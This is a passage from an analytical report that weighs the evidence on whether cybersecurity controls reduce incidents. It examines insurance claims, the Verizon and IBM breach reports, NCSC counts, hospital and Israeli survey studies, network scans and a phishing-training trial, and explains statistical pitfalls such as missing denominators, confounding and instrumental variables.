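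Insurers openly select their customers. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* states that its policyholders have 73% fewer claims than the industry average, and attributes this to a combination of factors that includes "data-driven risk selection", monitoring and advice. An insurer that is good at picking safe firms would have fewer claims even if its advice did nothing. To separate the two effects, it would have to track incidents at the firms it rejected, but those firms don't file claims with it.

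## Breach reports and public incident records

Unlike insurance claims, breach reports include many uninsured firms, because their publishers gather incidents from investigators, police and even criminals' own websites. But the reports leave out firms that had no breach, so they can describe in detail how attacks succeed without showing whether a control makes success less likely.

### How publishers compile the records

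The best-known breach report is an annual study by Verizon, a US telecoms company. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers, supply records. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases, then converts everything into VERIS, a common vocabulary for recording who attacked, what they did and what they affected.

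Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages, so each percentage describes only the cases where the value is known.

IBM uses "breach" more loosely. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a breach as an event that "potentially" puts confidential records at risk, so an exposed database can count even if no one took anything. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and found an average cost of $4.99 million per breach. The 2025 edition left out very small and very large breaches, covering only those of 2,960 to 113,620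 records. Its cost figures are estimates based on staff interviews and some extrapolation.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts the reports that its own incident team receives. According to *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026), in the year to August 2026 the team received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were "nationally significant".

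*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that many academic studies got their lists of victims from breach disclosures required by law, and that one academic's database of ransomware attacks, built from press reports, led to several more. Researchers can also collect names from leak sites, where ransomware gangs publish victims' names and data to pressure them to pay. Verizon now gathers records of extortion campaigns and ransomware gangs' activity in bulk.

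These sources miss different victims. Disclosure laws mostly concern personal data, so an attack that only stops a factory may not appear in breach reports. Journalists favour well-known victims. A victim that pays quickly may never appear on a leak site, so leak-site counts depend on how many victims pay. If gangs list every victim that refuses to pay, the same 1,000 attacks produce 500 names when half the victims refuse and 690 when 69% refuse, which is the share in Verizon's latest data.

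### The missing denominator

Suppose a report finds that 30% of breached firms lacked MFA. Whether that makes MFA look useful depends on how many firms lack it in general. Let *p* be the share of breached firms that lacked the control and *q* the share of all firms that lacked it. Then:

risk without the control ÷ risk with it = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)]

To see why, take *N* firms with *B* breached firms among them. The *qN* firms without the control include *pB* of the breached firms, and the (1 − *q*)*N* firms with it include the other (1 − *p*)*B*. Dividing the first group's breach rate by the second's gives the formula, because *B* and *N* cancel out. With *p* at 30%, the results are:

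| Share of all firms lacking MFA | Risk without MFA ÷ risk with it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.43 |

Collecting more breaches doesn't narrow this range. It makes *p* more precise but provides no information about *q*.

The security company Sophos (2026) found a lack of MFA in 59% of its cases. To interpret that, a reader needs the share of comparable firms that lack MFA by the same definition, and the available figures differ widely. Among Marsh McLennan's clients, 90% to 100% say they have MFA. If 10% of all firms lack it, the odds of lacking MFA are 13 times as high in Sophos's cases as among all firms. But Verizon cites a dataset in which 37% of organisations had an administrator account with MFA switched off on a cloud computing service, which gives an odds ratio of 2.5. If an investigator counts any unprotected login as a lack of MFA, more than 59% of ordinary firms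 might fail the same inspection, and the ratio would fall below 1.

IBM's latest study has a similar problem. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. If 80% of all organisations using AI lacked these controls, those without them were 2.9 times as likely to have such a breach as those with them. If 97% lacked them, those without were only 0.36 times as likely. Such controls are new, so a very high share is plausible. "Proper" is also a judgement, and people who have just been through a breach may readily judge their controls inadequate.

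In an appendix to Verizon's 2026 edition, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue acknowledges this limit, explaining that ransomware's presence in 48% of breaches doesn't mean that an organisation has a 48% chance of being attacked. An attack enters the data only if it succeeded, someone noticed it and a contributor had access to the record. But he also advises readers to compare their controls with those that failed in breaches, and lists this as strong evidence. An organisation with the same gaps, he writes, "may be more vulnerable than the baseline". That follows only if the gaps are less common among organisations in general than among those breached. Nearly every large firm has an unpatched machine somewhere, so finding one is weak evidence that a firm is at greater risk than others.

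### Controls and the cost of a breach

IBM compares organisations with and without particular controls, but every organisation in the comparison had a breach. In the 2026 edition, breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security than at those that used none. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that, of the 26 factors the 2023 edition related to cost, building security into software development had the largest association with lower costs, followed by staff training and by planning and testing the response to an attack.

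These results cover only what a breach costs once it has happened. They could help a firm decide how to limit damage, but not how to prevent breaches. A control that prevents breaches can even look harmful in this kind of study. In the invented example below, the control stops three-quarters of small breaches and no large ones.

| | 1,000 firms without the control | 1,000 firms with it |
|---|---|---|
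| Small breaches, at $1 million each | 80 | 20 |
| Large breaches, at $10 million each | 20 | 20 |
| Average cost of a breach | $2.8 million | $5.5 million |
| Total cost | $280 million | $220 million |

The control prevents 60 of 100 breaches and saves $60 million, but in a study of breached firms it would be associated with nearly double the average cost. Something similar might explain how two real findings can both be correct. IBM's 2023 edition associated moving to the cloud with more expensive breaches, while insurers found fewer claims among firms that used cloud email.

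The limits on breach size distort the comparison further. If a control lets a firm catch an intruder after only 500 records are compromised, the breach is too small for IBM's sample, so the study leaves out one of the control's best results.

IBM acknowledges in the 2025 edition that it gives no margins of error because it did not sample scientifically, and that it did not test whether organisations that declined to take part were different. It believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security, and it can't determine how far factors it left out explain the results. Firms that automate much of their security probably differ from those that automate none in budget, staff and age of systems. IBM, which sells security software, calls the $1.93 million "cost savings", but the study shows only a difference between two groups of firms.

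### Unreported breaches

Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported and that victims don't yet know about many more. It has no way to count them. In the year the NCSC received 1,831 reports, it warned 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. These figures don't give a reporting rate, because a suspicion can be wrong and a warning can arrive before any harm, but the agency evidently sees signs of trouble at many more organisations than come to it for help. Even when a firm reports a breach, its lawyers may keep the investigators' findings confidential.

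If every kind of firm left the same share of its breaches unreported, the formula would still work, because the total number of breached firms cancels out. But a firm that neglects MFA may also neglect the monitoring that would reveal an intruder. Suppose a third of all firms lack MFA and they account for half of all breached firms, so the true ratio is 2. If they detect and report their breaches half as often as other firms do, they make up only a third of the breached firms on record. The calculated ratio is then 1, so MFA appears to have no effect even though it halves the risk.

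### Why trends mislead

The NCSC's counts moved in opposite directions between 2025 and 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives the earlier year's totals, which make the comparison possible:

| Year to August | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents needing support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
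| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

Someone could use the first row to argue that British security got worse, and the last to argue that it improved enormously. The NCSC cautions that incident reporting doesn't follow a simple yearly trend, and that past peaks often came from a small number of very significant incidents. It also thinks its early warnings probably prevented some incidents. Hinton asked whether the agency had measured both years in the same way, but had not received an answer when the article appeared.

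The definitions and contributors behind Verizon's data change over time. Stolen or guessed login details were the first step in 22% of breaches in the 2025 edition and 13% in the 2026 edition. But the 2026 edition had a new category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to talk a victim into helping, often by phone. Without the new category, the 2026 figure would have been 16%, so relabelling accounted for a third of the apparent fall.

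The mix of cases also affects the results, though less visibly. Staff mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person, made up 25% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Employees may have become more careful, but adding other kinds of cases could also produce this fall. If a dataset of 10,000 breaches contains 2,500 mistakes and the publisher adds 20,000 records from extortion campaigns, the share of mistakes drops from 25% to about 8% even though their number is unchanged. Verizon expanded its bulk collection for the 2026 edition, and it warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because samples are so plentiful.

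The same change could have raised the share of breaches that began with an exploited software flaw, which went from 20% to 31%. One gang with one flaw can attack hundreds of firms, and each counts as a separate breach. Verizon gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points for its breach data as a whole, but this covers only chance variation in sampling, not the effect of contributors joining or leaving.

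IBM recruits a different sample of organisations each year and matches it to earlier samples on characteristics such as industry and headcount. The 12% rise in average cost in 2026 therefore comes from comparing two different groups of about 600 organisations each, and IBM gives no margin of error for either.

### What entry routes can show

Breach reports are much better evidence of how attackers get in than of whether controls reduce incidents. An investigator can often trace an intrusion to a particular login or device without knowing anything about firms that weren't breached. According to Hinton, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations came through four routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote access services. That narrows the list of controls worth testing first. Patching addresses the application flaws, while MFA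 addresses account misuse and some phishing.

How attackers got in also limits what a control could have achieved. Verizon finds that, excluding staff errors and misuse by insiders, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Perfect patching could therefore have blocked the first step in at most 31% of those breaches. The real effect would be smaller, because some attackers would have found another way in and some flaws had no patch yet. One analysis that Verizon cites found that attackers were using 29% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities before anyone had disclosed them.

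Counting only the first step of each breach understates the maximum share of breaches that login controls could prevent. Attackers used stolen or guessed login details at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began that way. A firm that looked only at first steps could invest too little in MFA.

The ranking of attack routes depends partly on how an analyst groups them, so Verizon and Sophos disagree less than they appear to. Verizon ranks exploited flaws first, whereas Sophos reports that attackers increasingly rely on valid accounts. But Sophos groups stolen credentials, password guessing and phishing together as attacks on identity. Verizon's figures for credentials (13%), phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%) add up to about 35% of breaches if few fall into two categories, which is more than the 31% for exploited flaws.

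Finer categories are more useful for choosing a control. An email filter can stop a phishing message but not a caller who persuades the help desk to reset a password, so Verizon recommends different rules and training for pretexting.

Investigators can't always determine how an intruder got in. Sophos reports that missing logs due to retention limits doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls kept records for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. If an intruder waited two weeks before doing anything visible, the evidence of entry may be gone. Figures on entry routes therefore probably underrepresent attackers who wait.

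### Adding the firms that escaped

A case-control study could supply the missing denominator without tracking every firm in the economy. Researchers start with breached firms (the cases) and choose similar firms that had no breach over the same period (the comparison firms, which epidemiologists call "controls"). They then check which firms in each group had the security control just before the date of the breach.

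Comparing breached firms with a comparison group suits rare events because it requires fewer firms. Suppose 60 of 200 breached firms lacked MFA, compared with 20 of 200 comparison firms. The odds ratio is 3.9, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 6.7. If 2% of firms are breached each year, researchers who instead followed a random group of firms would need about 10,000 of them to observe 200 breached firms in one year.

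Because none of the comparison firms had a breach, the result is an odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio only when breaches are rare. If 2% of firms without a control and 1% of firms with it have a breach, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. If the rates are 20% and 10%, the risk ratio is still 2, but the odds ratio is 2.25.

Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore used this design in *Identifying Risk Factors for Webserver Compromise* (2014), comparing hacked web servers with a random sample of .com servers. Servers with outdated versions of WordPress, a popular program for running websites, were less likely to have been hacked than servers with newer versions. Vasek and Moore suggest that so few sites still ran the old versions that attackers had little reason to target them. The study shows that the method is practical, but it compared servers rather than firms.

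Verizon already has roughly the two kinds of data that a study of firms would need, breach records and patching records. Its 2026 edition draws on patching data from more than 13,000 organisations, which fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US catalogue that scanners found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. This drop may be connected to the rise in exploited flaws, but Verizon can't check whether the slow patchers were the ones that had breaches, because its breach records are anonymous.

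Choosing the comparison firms is the hardest part. They should be firms that would have appeared among the cases if they had been breached. For Sophos's cases, that means other Sophos customers, since a random business might have called a different investigator or none. Matching by size and industry controls for two confounders, but not for the quality of management. Some comparison firms will also have had breaches they never noticed, which again biases the comparison against detection tools such as EDR.

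Researchers also need to inspect breached firms and comparison firms in the same way. After a breach, investigators may search a firm for weeks and find the one login without MFA. A comparison firm might only fill in a questionnaire and answer that it has MFA. Suppose a login without MFA makes no difference to risk, and 40% of the firms in each group have one. If investigators find all of them at the breached firms, but only 10% of comparison firms report one, researchers will wrongly conclude that a login without MFA multiplies the risk by six. For systems that face the internet, they can avoid this by using network scans that recorded both groups in the same way before anyone knew which firms would be breached.

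## Surveys of firms and scans of their networks

Researchers who survey firms or scan their networks from outside can include firms that had no incident, so their studies have the denominator that breach reports lack. But several of these studies have produced the odd result that organisations with more security have more incidents.

### More security, more breaches

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. It counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, from antivirus software and firewalls to fingerprint scanners, and matched the counts to 938 breaches. A breach meant unauthorised access that compromised sensitive data or could have done so, including access by staff who bypassed the rules to save time. At the start of the period, each extra technology was associated with about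 40% higher odds of a breach, the opposite of what Angst and colleagues expected. The association grew slightly over the years.

Reverse causality is an obvious possible explanation, especially because the study used each hospital's average number of technologies over the whole period. If a hospital had a breach in 2006 and bought three products in 2008, those purchases would raise the average that the study compared with the earlier breach. Angst and colleagues checked for this by using one year's technologies to predict later years' breaches, and one year's breaches to predict later purchases. The results hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that reverse causality explains the whole result. But the public list of breaches they used began only in 2005, so a hospital that bought its security after a breach in 2004 would look like one that had invested early.

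The method of counting may matter more. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most of the hospitals used a system that identifies patients across the whole chain, so a breach could easily affect them all. A single breach at a chain of 50 hospitals therefore counts 50 times. If large chains buy more security technology, more security will go with more recorded breaches even if it has no effect on any hospital's risk. It looks as if a few chains had a large influence on the yearly totals, because the number of hospitals with a breach rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007.

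Angst and colleagues suggest, as a topic for further research, that publicity about new security systems attracts hackers, or that hackers take a hospital's large security purchases as a sign that it has valuable data. Either effect could explain some attacks from outside, but not breaches that staff caused by accident.

Angst and colleagues' main explanation is that some hospitals adopt technology "symbolically", to satisfy regulators and other outsiders, while others build it into their daily work. In the symbolic group, more security was associated with a growing risk of breaches, while the trend in the other group was not statistically significant. The explanation is plausible, but nobody observed how any hospital used its technology. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their breaches changed over time, so it is not surprising that the groups had different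 trends. The researchers chose the labels afterwards.

### Threat, exposure, security and harm

Woods and Böhme offer a more general way to understand such results, using a causal model of threat, exposure, security and harm. Threat means the attacks an organisation faces, and without it there is no harm. Exposure increases the harm a given threat causes, and security reduces that harm.

von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg (2022), in *More Security, less Harm?*, explain that the full model has two kinds of exposure. Surface exposure consists of the ways into an organisation, such as its connected systems and branch offices. Asset exposure is what attackers could take or damage once inside. The model also separates security that prevents a compromise from security that limits the damage afterwards.

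Suppose a bank faces 100 serious attacks a year and stops 95% of them, while a small shop faces four and stops 75%. The bank has five incidents and the shop has one, so a study that compares only security and harm would find more incidents at the organisation with better security. The bank probably also bought its security because it expected those attacks, so threat and exposure affect both its level of security and its number of incidents.

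Researchers using the model need to measure threat, which is particularly hard to observe. Von Skarczinski and colleagues applied the model to a telephone survey of 5,000 German firms in 2018 and 2019, but they had no adequate measure of threat and had to assume that firm characteristics such as size reflected it. They also studied the cost of each firm's most severe incident, so their main analysis covers only the 493 firms that had an incident, could say what it cost and answered all the other relevant questions. Like IBM's study of breach costs, the analysis can't show whether security prevented incidents at other firms.

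Security vendors can get closer to measuring threat because their products record attacks on customers. Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure* separates "attack pressure" from exposure and damage, and reports that attack pressure and exposure varied substantially among organisations in the same industry. If that is generally true, adjusting for industry removes only part of the difference in threat.

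### Investment before and after a breach

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied 2,386 US hospitals over five years and separated security that hospitals bought before a breach from security they bought in response to one. They used a hazard model, which estimates how quickly breaches occur in different groups. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means a lower rate of breaches.

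In a version of the analysis based on estimated spending, each additional unit of proactive investment had a hazard ratio of 0.960, or about 4% fewer breaches. For reactive investment, the ratio was 0.998. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, concludes that proactive investment gives hospitals better protection at lower cost.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the 95% intervals overlap. They run from about 0.93 to 0.99 for proactive investment and from 0.97 to 1.04 for reactive investment, so the two kinds of spending could have the same modest effect. Also, only hospitals that have already had a breach make reactive investments, and whatever made them vulnerable the first time may still be there.

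Another result could be explained by confounding from good management. Where a law put pressure on hospitals to invest, the hazard ratio for proactive investment rose to about 0.99, leaving almost no benefit. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investment works better, perhaps because hospitals learn more from it. But hospitals that invest without pressure are probably better run in other ways. If a law makes badly run hospitals buy the same products, proactive investment is no longer a sign of good management, and its apparent benefit shrinks even if the products work equally well everywhere.

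The two hospital studies reached opposite conclusions partly because they treated hospital size and hospital chains differently. Between 2005 and 2010, Angst and colleagues recorded breaches at 515 hospitals, while Kwon and Johnson found 234. Angst and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that they counted every hospital in a breached chain. Kwon and Johnson adjusted for the number of beds, which had a hazard ratio of nearly 5. Angst and colleagues used bed numbers only to predict which of the two groups a hospital belonged to, so their estimate of the effect of security on breaches may partly reflect hospital size.

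### The Israeli survey

The most ambitious attempt to solve the problem of timing is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore, Riordan and Barnir. It used a survey that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics and National Cyber Directorate sent to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees, leaving out agriculture, finance, education and health. The law required firms to answer, and 2,020 (81%) did. The researchers analysed the anonymised answers in a secure room at the bureau and could take away only results that it had cleared.

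The survey asked which of 20 security controls each firm had and whether it had to "handle any cyber security attacks" in the previous 12 months. It also asked about a directive of more than 140 pages, issued in June 2017, in which the directorate set out how organisations should defend themselves. The study covers the 993 firms that knew about the directive. On average they had 15 of the 20 controls, and 46% had handled an attack.

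As in the hospital study, firms with more controls reported more incidents. Each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point increase in the chance of an incident, even after adjustment for characteristics such as revenue, number of employees and use of cloud services. The survey didn't ask when firms had adopted their controls, so the researchers couldn't exclude controls bought after an attack. They used an instrumental variable instead.

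### How an instrumental variable works

An instrumental variable is something that changes how many controls a firm has but has no other connection with its incidents. A lottery would be ideal. Suppose a government picks half of all firms at random and pays for extra controls at those firms. A year later, the winners have two more controls on average than the losers, and 40% of winners have had an incident, compared with 50% of losers. The lottery reduced the share of firms with an incident by 10 percentage points. If it did so only through the two extra controls, each control reduced that share by an average of 5 points.

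This calculation compares winners with losers, whatever controls they ended up with. Some losers will have bought controls after an attack, but that doesn't bias the result as it would in a comparison between firms with many controls and firms with few. In general:

effect of one control = difference in incident rates between the two groups ÷ difference in their average number of controls

Israel had no lottery, so the researchers used the directive, comparing the 384 firms that reported implementing it in full with the 609 that had implemented it partly or not at all. They reasoned that the first group was more vigilant and had probably adopted more controls before the 12 months the survey asked about.

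| | Implemented in full | Implemented partly or not at all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an incident | 42% | 49% | −7 points |
| Average number of controls | 15.8 | 14.7 | +1.1 |

Dividing −7 by 1.1 gives a fall of about 6 points for each additional control. The full analysis also adjusts for firm characteristics. Its first stage estimates that a firm has 1.24 more controls if it implemented the directive. Its second stage relates incidents to the number of controls that the first stage predicts, ignoring the rest of the variation between firms. This gives a fall of 4.7 points per control.

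The researchers repeated the analysis, this time looking at whether a firm had all six of these basic controls: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, protection against malware, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. In the table, a positive number means more incidents.

| | Without the instrument | With the instrument | 95% interval with the instrument |
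|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional control | +2.3 points | −4.7 points | −10.2 to +0.8 |
| Having all six basic controls | +9.5 points | −37.9 points | −81 to +5 |

In the study's example of large firms with high revenue that use cloud services and sell online, adopting all six basic controls reduces the modelled chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Having 18 controls instead of 13 reduces it from 81% to 58%.

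These figures have wide margins of error. Both intervals in the table include zero, and the p-value is 0.09, so if controls had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers note that the result passes a one-tailed test at the usual 5% level, but using that test means deciding in advance that only a reduction in incidents is of interest.

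The results for the six basic controls and for the number of controls are also not independent, because both start from the same adjusted gap of about 5.8 points between firms that fully implemented the directive and the rest. If the number of controls explains the whole gap, each control accounts for 4.7 points (5.8 divided by the 1.24 extra controls that full implementers had). If the six basic controls explain it, having all six accounts for 38 points (5.8 divided by 0.154, because full implementers were 15.4 points more likely to have all six).

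Firms with all six basic controls had 18 controls on average, and other firms had 13. The two modelled results therefore describe roughly the same change, but one is a fall of 38 points and the other 23. The larger figure may overstate the effect of the six basic controls because it includes any benefit from vigilant firms' other controls. The smaller figure is safer, though it relies on the assumption that every additional control has the same effect.

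### Testing the Israeli result

An instrument has to be strong, meaning that it must clearly change the number of controls, and this one is. The study reports a first-stage F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts the controls, of about 26, above the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10.

It is much less certain that the directive affected incidents only through the controls in the survey. Firms decided for themselves whether to implement it, and the researchers interpret that decision as a sign of vigilance. They argue that vigilance is as good as randomly assigned, because firms that look alike in the data can differ in it, and that it reduces incidents only by leading firms to adopt controls.

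Neither argument is fully convincing. A vigilant firm may also respond to alerts faster, configure its systems more carefully and retire risky software sooner. The survey recorded only a yes or a no for each control, so it would miss these improvements. A firm that followed 140 pages of guidance surely made changes that the survey's 20 questions didn't cover.

Even a small effect of this kind would matter because the two groups differed by only about one control. If other habits of vigilant firms account for 3 of the 7 points in the simple comparison, the estimated effect of each control falls from about 6 points to less than 4. If those habits account for all 7 points, the controls had no effect.

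The study also gives incident rates for firms that had all six basic controls and firms that didn't:

| | Implemented in full | Implemented partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

Among firms with all six controls, those that had fully implemented the directive were 18 points less likely to have had an incident. The researchers attribute this to timing, since many of the other firms may have bought their controls after an attack. The table gives some support to this explanation. Vigilance could also produce the gap directly, but we would then expect a large gap in the bottom row too, and it is only 3 points.

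The researchers acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the directive because of an attack, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. They therefore call their estimate conservative. That is true for this problem, but if vigilance reduces incidents in other ways, that would bias the estimate upward, and the data don't show which error is larger.

Firms' willingness to admit to attacks could also matter. The state asked whether firms had followed its own guidance, and a firm that wanted to make a good impression might claim full implementation and conceal an attack. The researchers consider the answers honest because only 39% of the firms, 384 in all, claimed full implementation. But if 27 of those 384 concealed an attack, that would be enough to create the whole 7-point gap.

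The outcome is also much broader than a breach. In the survey, handling an attack included dealing with failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled one reported any harm, too few for the researchers to analyse. The fall from 80% to 42% therefore refers to attacks that needed a response. The study's abstract describes this as a lower likelihood of "being breached", which the data can't show. If an email filter deletes a malicious message before anyone notices it, the firm has one fewer attack to handle, even if staff would have ignored the message.

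Finally, the researchers acknowledge that their study can't identify which controls worked. One of the six basic controls is a password policy, with examples that include regular resets and mixed characters. These same rules led US users to choose predictable passwords. The six controls could be effective together even if the password policy does harm.

Despite these problems, the survey is unusually good evidence because it has a known population, a high response rate and firms from many industries, and it records both controls and incidents. Using the instrument also changed the association between controls and incidents from positive to negative, as expected if reverse causality had been hiding a real benefit. The survey makes it more likely that controls as a group reduce the attacks that firms have to deal with, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

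### Scanning from outside

Scans avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys. Firms can't exaggerate what a scan finds, and each scan has a date, so a researcher can use the state of a network in March to predict incidents in April or later.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study by Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman that followed the networks of Fortune 500 companies over time. The number of open ports predicted several signs of compromise, including activity by botnets, which are groups of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Attackers can get in through an open port, so the link makes technical sense. But firms with more services and computers will also tend to have both more open ports and more machines that can be infected.

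Scan data also link slow patching to insurance claims. The security-rating company BitSight and the broker Marsh compared scans with claims from November 2018 to June 2021. Patching speed was the second-best predictor of a claim, behind BitSight's overall security score, which includes patching speed. It also ranked second in Marsh's study with another rating company, SecurityScorecard. This replication is helpful, though Marsh was involved in both studies.

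Slow patching can predict insurance claims without causing them. An insurer can set prices using the correlation alone, but a firm that wants to avoid a claim needs to know whether faster patching would help or whether slow patching is just a symptom of an overworked IT department. Gandal, Riordan and Bublil (2020) faced this problem in *A New Approach to Quantifying, Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk*, which used data on 990 small and medium-sized British firms from Kovrr, a cyber risk modelling company that employed Bublil. The data covered known weaknesses, precautions, attempted email attacks and breaches, but only at one point in time. They describe their results as correlations and conclude that they need to track firms over time.

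### What the web-hosting study found

*Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a study of 1,259 companies that host many customers' websites on shared servers, shows that scans can be misleading but can also reveal a lot. It scanned about 442,000 websites for 15 features, including whether software was up to date and whether browser protections were switched on. It then counted how many of each host's websites appeared on lists of phishing and malware sites.

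Web hosts with more outdated content management systems, the programs that people use to build and edit websites, had more phishing sites, even after adjustment for the host's size. But the association reversed when the researchers also adjusted for how many websites used any content management system. Having such a system made a website a target, and hosts with many of them also had many outdated ones.

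The researchers concluded that no single feature could be trusted as a cause, so the reversal doesn't mean that outdated software is safer. They therefore combined the 15 features into four broader measures of security effort, reasoning that a company that takes care over visible details probably also takes precautions that scans can't detect.

In this study, size explained 71% of the variation in abuse. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* refers to "tens" of security indicators, but there were 15. The four measures based on them raised the explained share to 74% for malware and 76% for phishing.

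Those small increases are consistent with a large effect. Hosts in the best tenth for web application security had less than a quarter of the phishing that the model predicts for hosts of the same size in the worst tenth. Security still explains little of the overall variation because hosts differ so much in size. If one host has 1,000 websites and another has a million, size alone can produce a thousandfold difference in abuse. A fourfold difference from security is small by comparison, but it matters a great deal to the host and its customers.

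The measure of application security combines whether software is outdated, whether its version number is hidden and whether the software is absent. A website with no content management system or administration panel scored best, above one running an up-to-date version. The fourfold difference therefore mixes the benefit of patching with the benefit of having less software to attack. The researchers recommend patching in particular, which this measure does not fully support.

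The study also scanned a separate sample of websites that had not been compromised. It can therefore show that hosts with more secure websites had less abuse, but not that the insecure websites were the ones attackers used.

### What scanners can't see

Scans can be wrong even about the systems they reach. One Dutch hosting provider in the study fixed flaws in its customers' software without changing the version number, so its patched websites looked outdated.

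A larger problem is that scans miss most controls inside a firm, such as backups and monitoring. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* calls the resulting bias a "searchlight effect", because the controls that are easy to measure end up with the most evidence.

The bias also affects the results for visible controls, because a study can attribute the effects of invisible controls to them. Suppose that round-the-clock monitoring cuts a firm's annual risk of an incident from 6% to 2%, and that fast patching does nothing. If 80% of fast patchers have monitoring but only 20% of slow patchers do, then 2.8% of fast patchers and 5.2% of slow patchers will have an incident. A scanner can't detect the monitoring, so a study would find that fast patching cuts risk by almost half.

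There is still a good argument for scans, because many attackers choose their victims by scanning for the same open ports and outdated software. For these attacks, a scan records much of the information that determines who becomes a victim. But most of the breaches in Verizon's data began in other ways, such as phishing or a stolen password, which a scan for flaws would not have revealed.

### Following the same firms over time

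A panel study observes the same firms repeatedly, so researchers can compare each firm before and after it adopts a control. Lasting differences between firms, such as industry or a cautious culture, then have little effect on the comparison. The UK government's Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey, for example, covers the same medium and large businesses and charities in successive years.

*Where is IT in Information Security?* uses an eight-year panel of 260 US-listed companies, and allows for the possibility that investment affects breaches and breaches affect investment. It concludes that investing in security measures alone may not prevent breaches, and that firms also need greater awareness of security. This fits the hospital study's suggestion that technology does little unless an organisation changes how it works. But the Israeli researchers report that the 260-company study measured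 awareness by counting security-related terms in regulatory filings. A company with careful lawyers might use more of those terms even if its staff know little about phishing.

Panels also don't remove confounding by other changes made at the same time as the control. A new head of security may introduce MFA, replace old servers and hire more staff in the same year, and the combined effect will look like the effect of MFA alone.

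Sample size is another constraint, since only firms that change their controls are informative. Suppose a survey re-interviews 600 firms and 8% of them, or 48, adopt a particular control during the year. If a tenth of those 48 would normally have a serious incident in a year, and the control halves the risk, the expected number of firms with an incident falls from about five to between two and three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

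Regular scans can cheaply track thousands of firms and show when their public systems changed, but researchers still depend on firms to tell them about internal controls. The Israeli researchers recommend adding direct observation of controls and attacks to surveys like theirs.

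## Randomised trials and account records

Phishing training is unusually easy to test in a randomised trial. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. Many employers already send their staff harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who clicks, so to run a trial they only have to show different pages to different people.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

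Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a 2023 trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received one fake phishing message a month for eight months, from a set of ten. The trial randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a static page of advice, an interactive exercise, or a version of either that pointed out the warning signs in the message they had just clicked. Members of each group were split among the same four sequences of messages, so trained and untrained staff received the same messages in the same months.

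On a simple average of the ten messages, about 14% of the control group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for the message, the month and earlier clicks, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups (95% interval 5% to 14%). Training therefore probably reduced clicking, but the choice of message had a much larger effect.

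| Subject of the fake message | Control group: share who clicked | Trained groups: range |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Replacing the password message with the vacation message multiplied clicks by about 17. Training reduced them by about an eighth.

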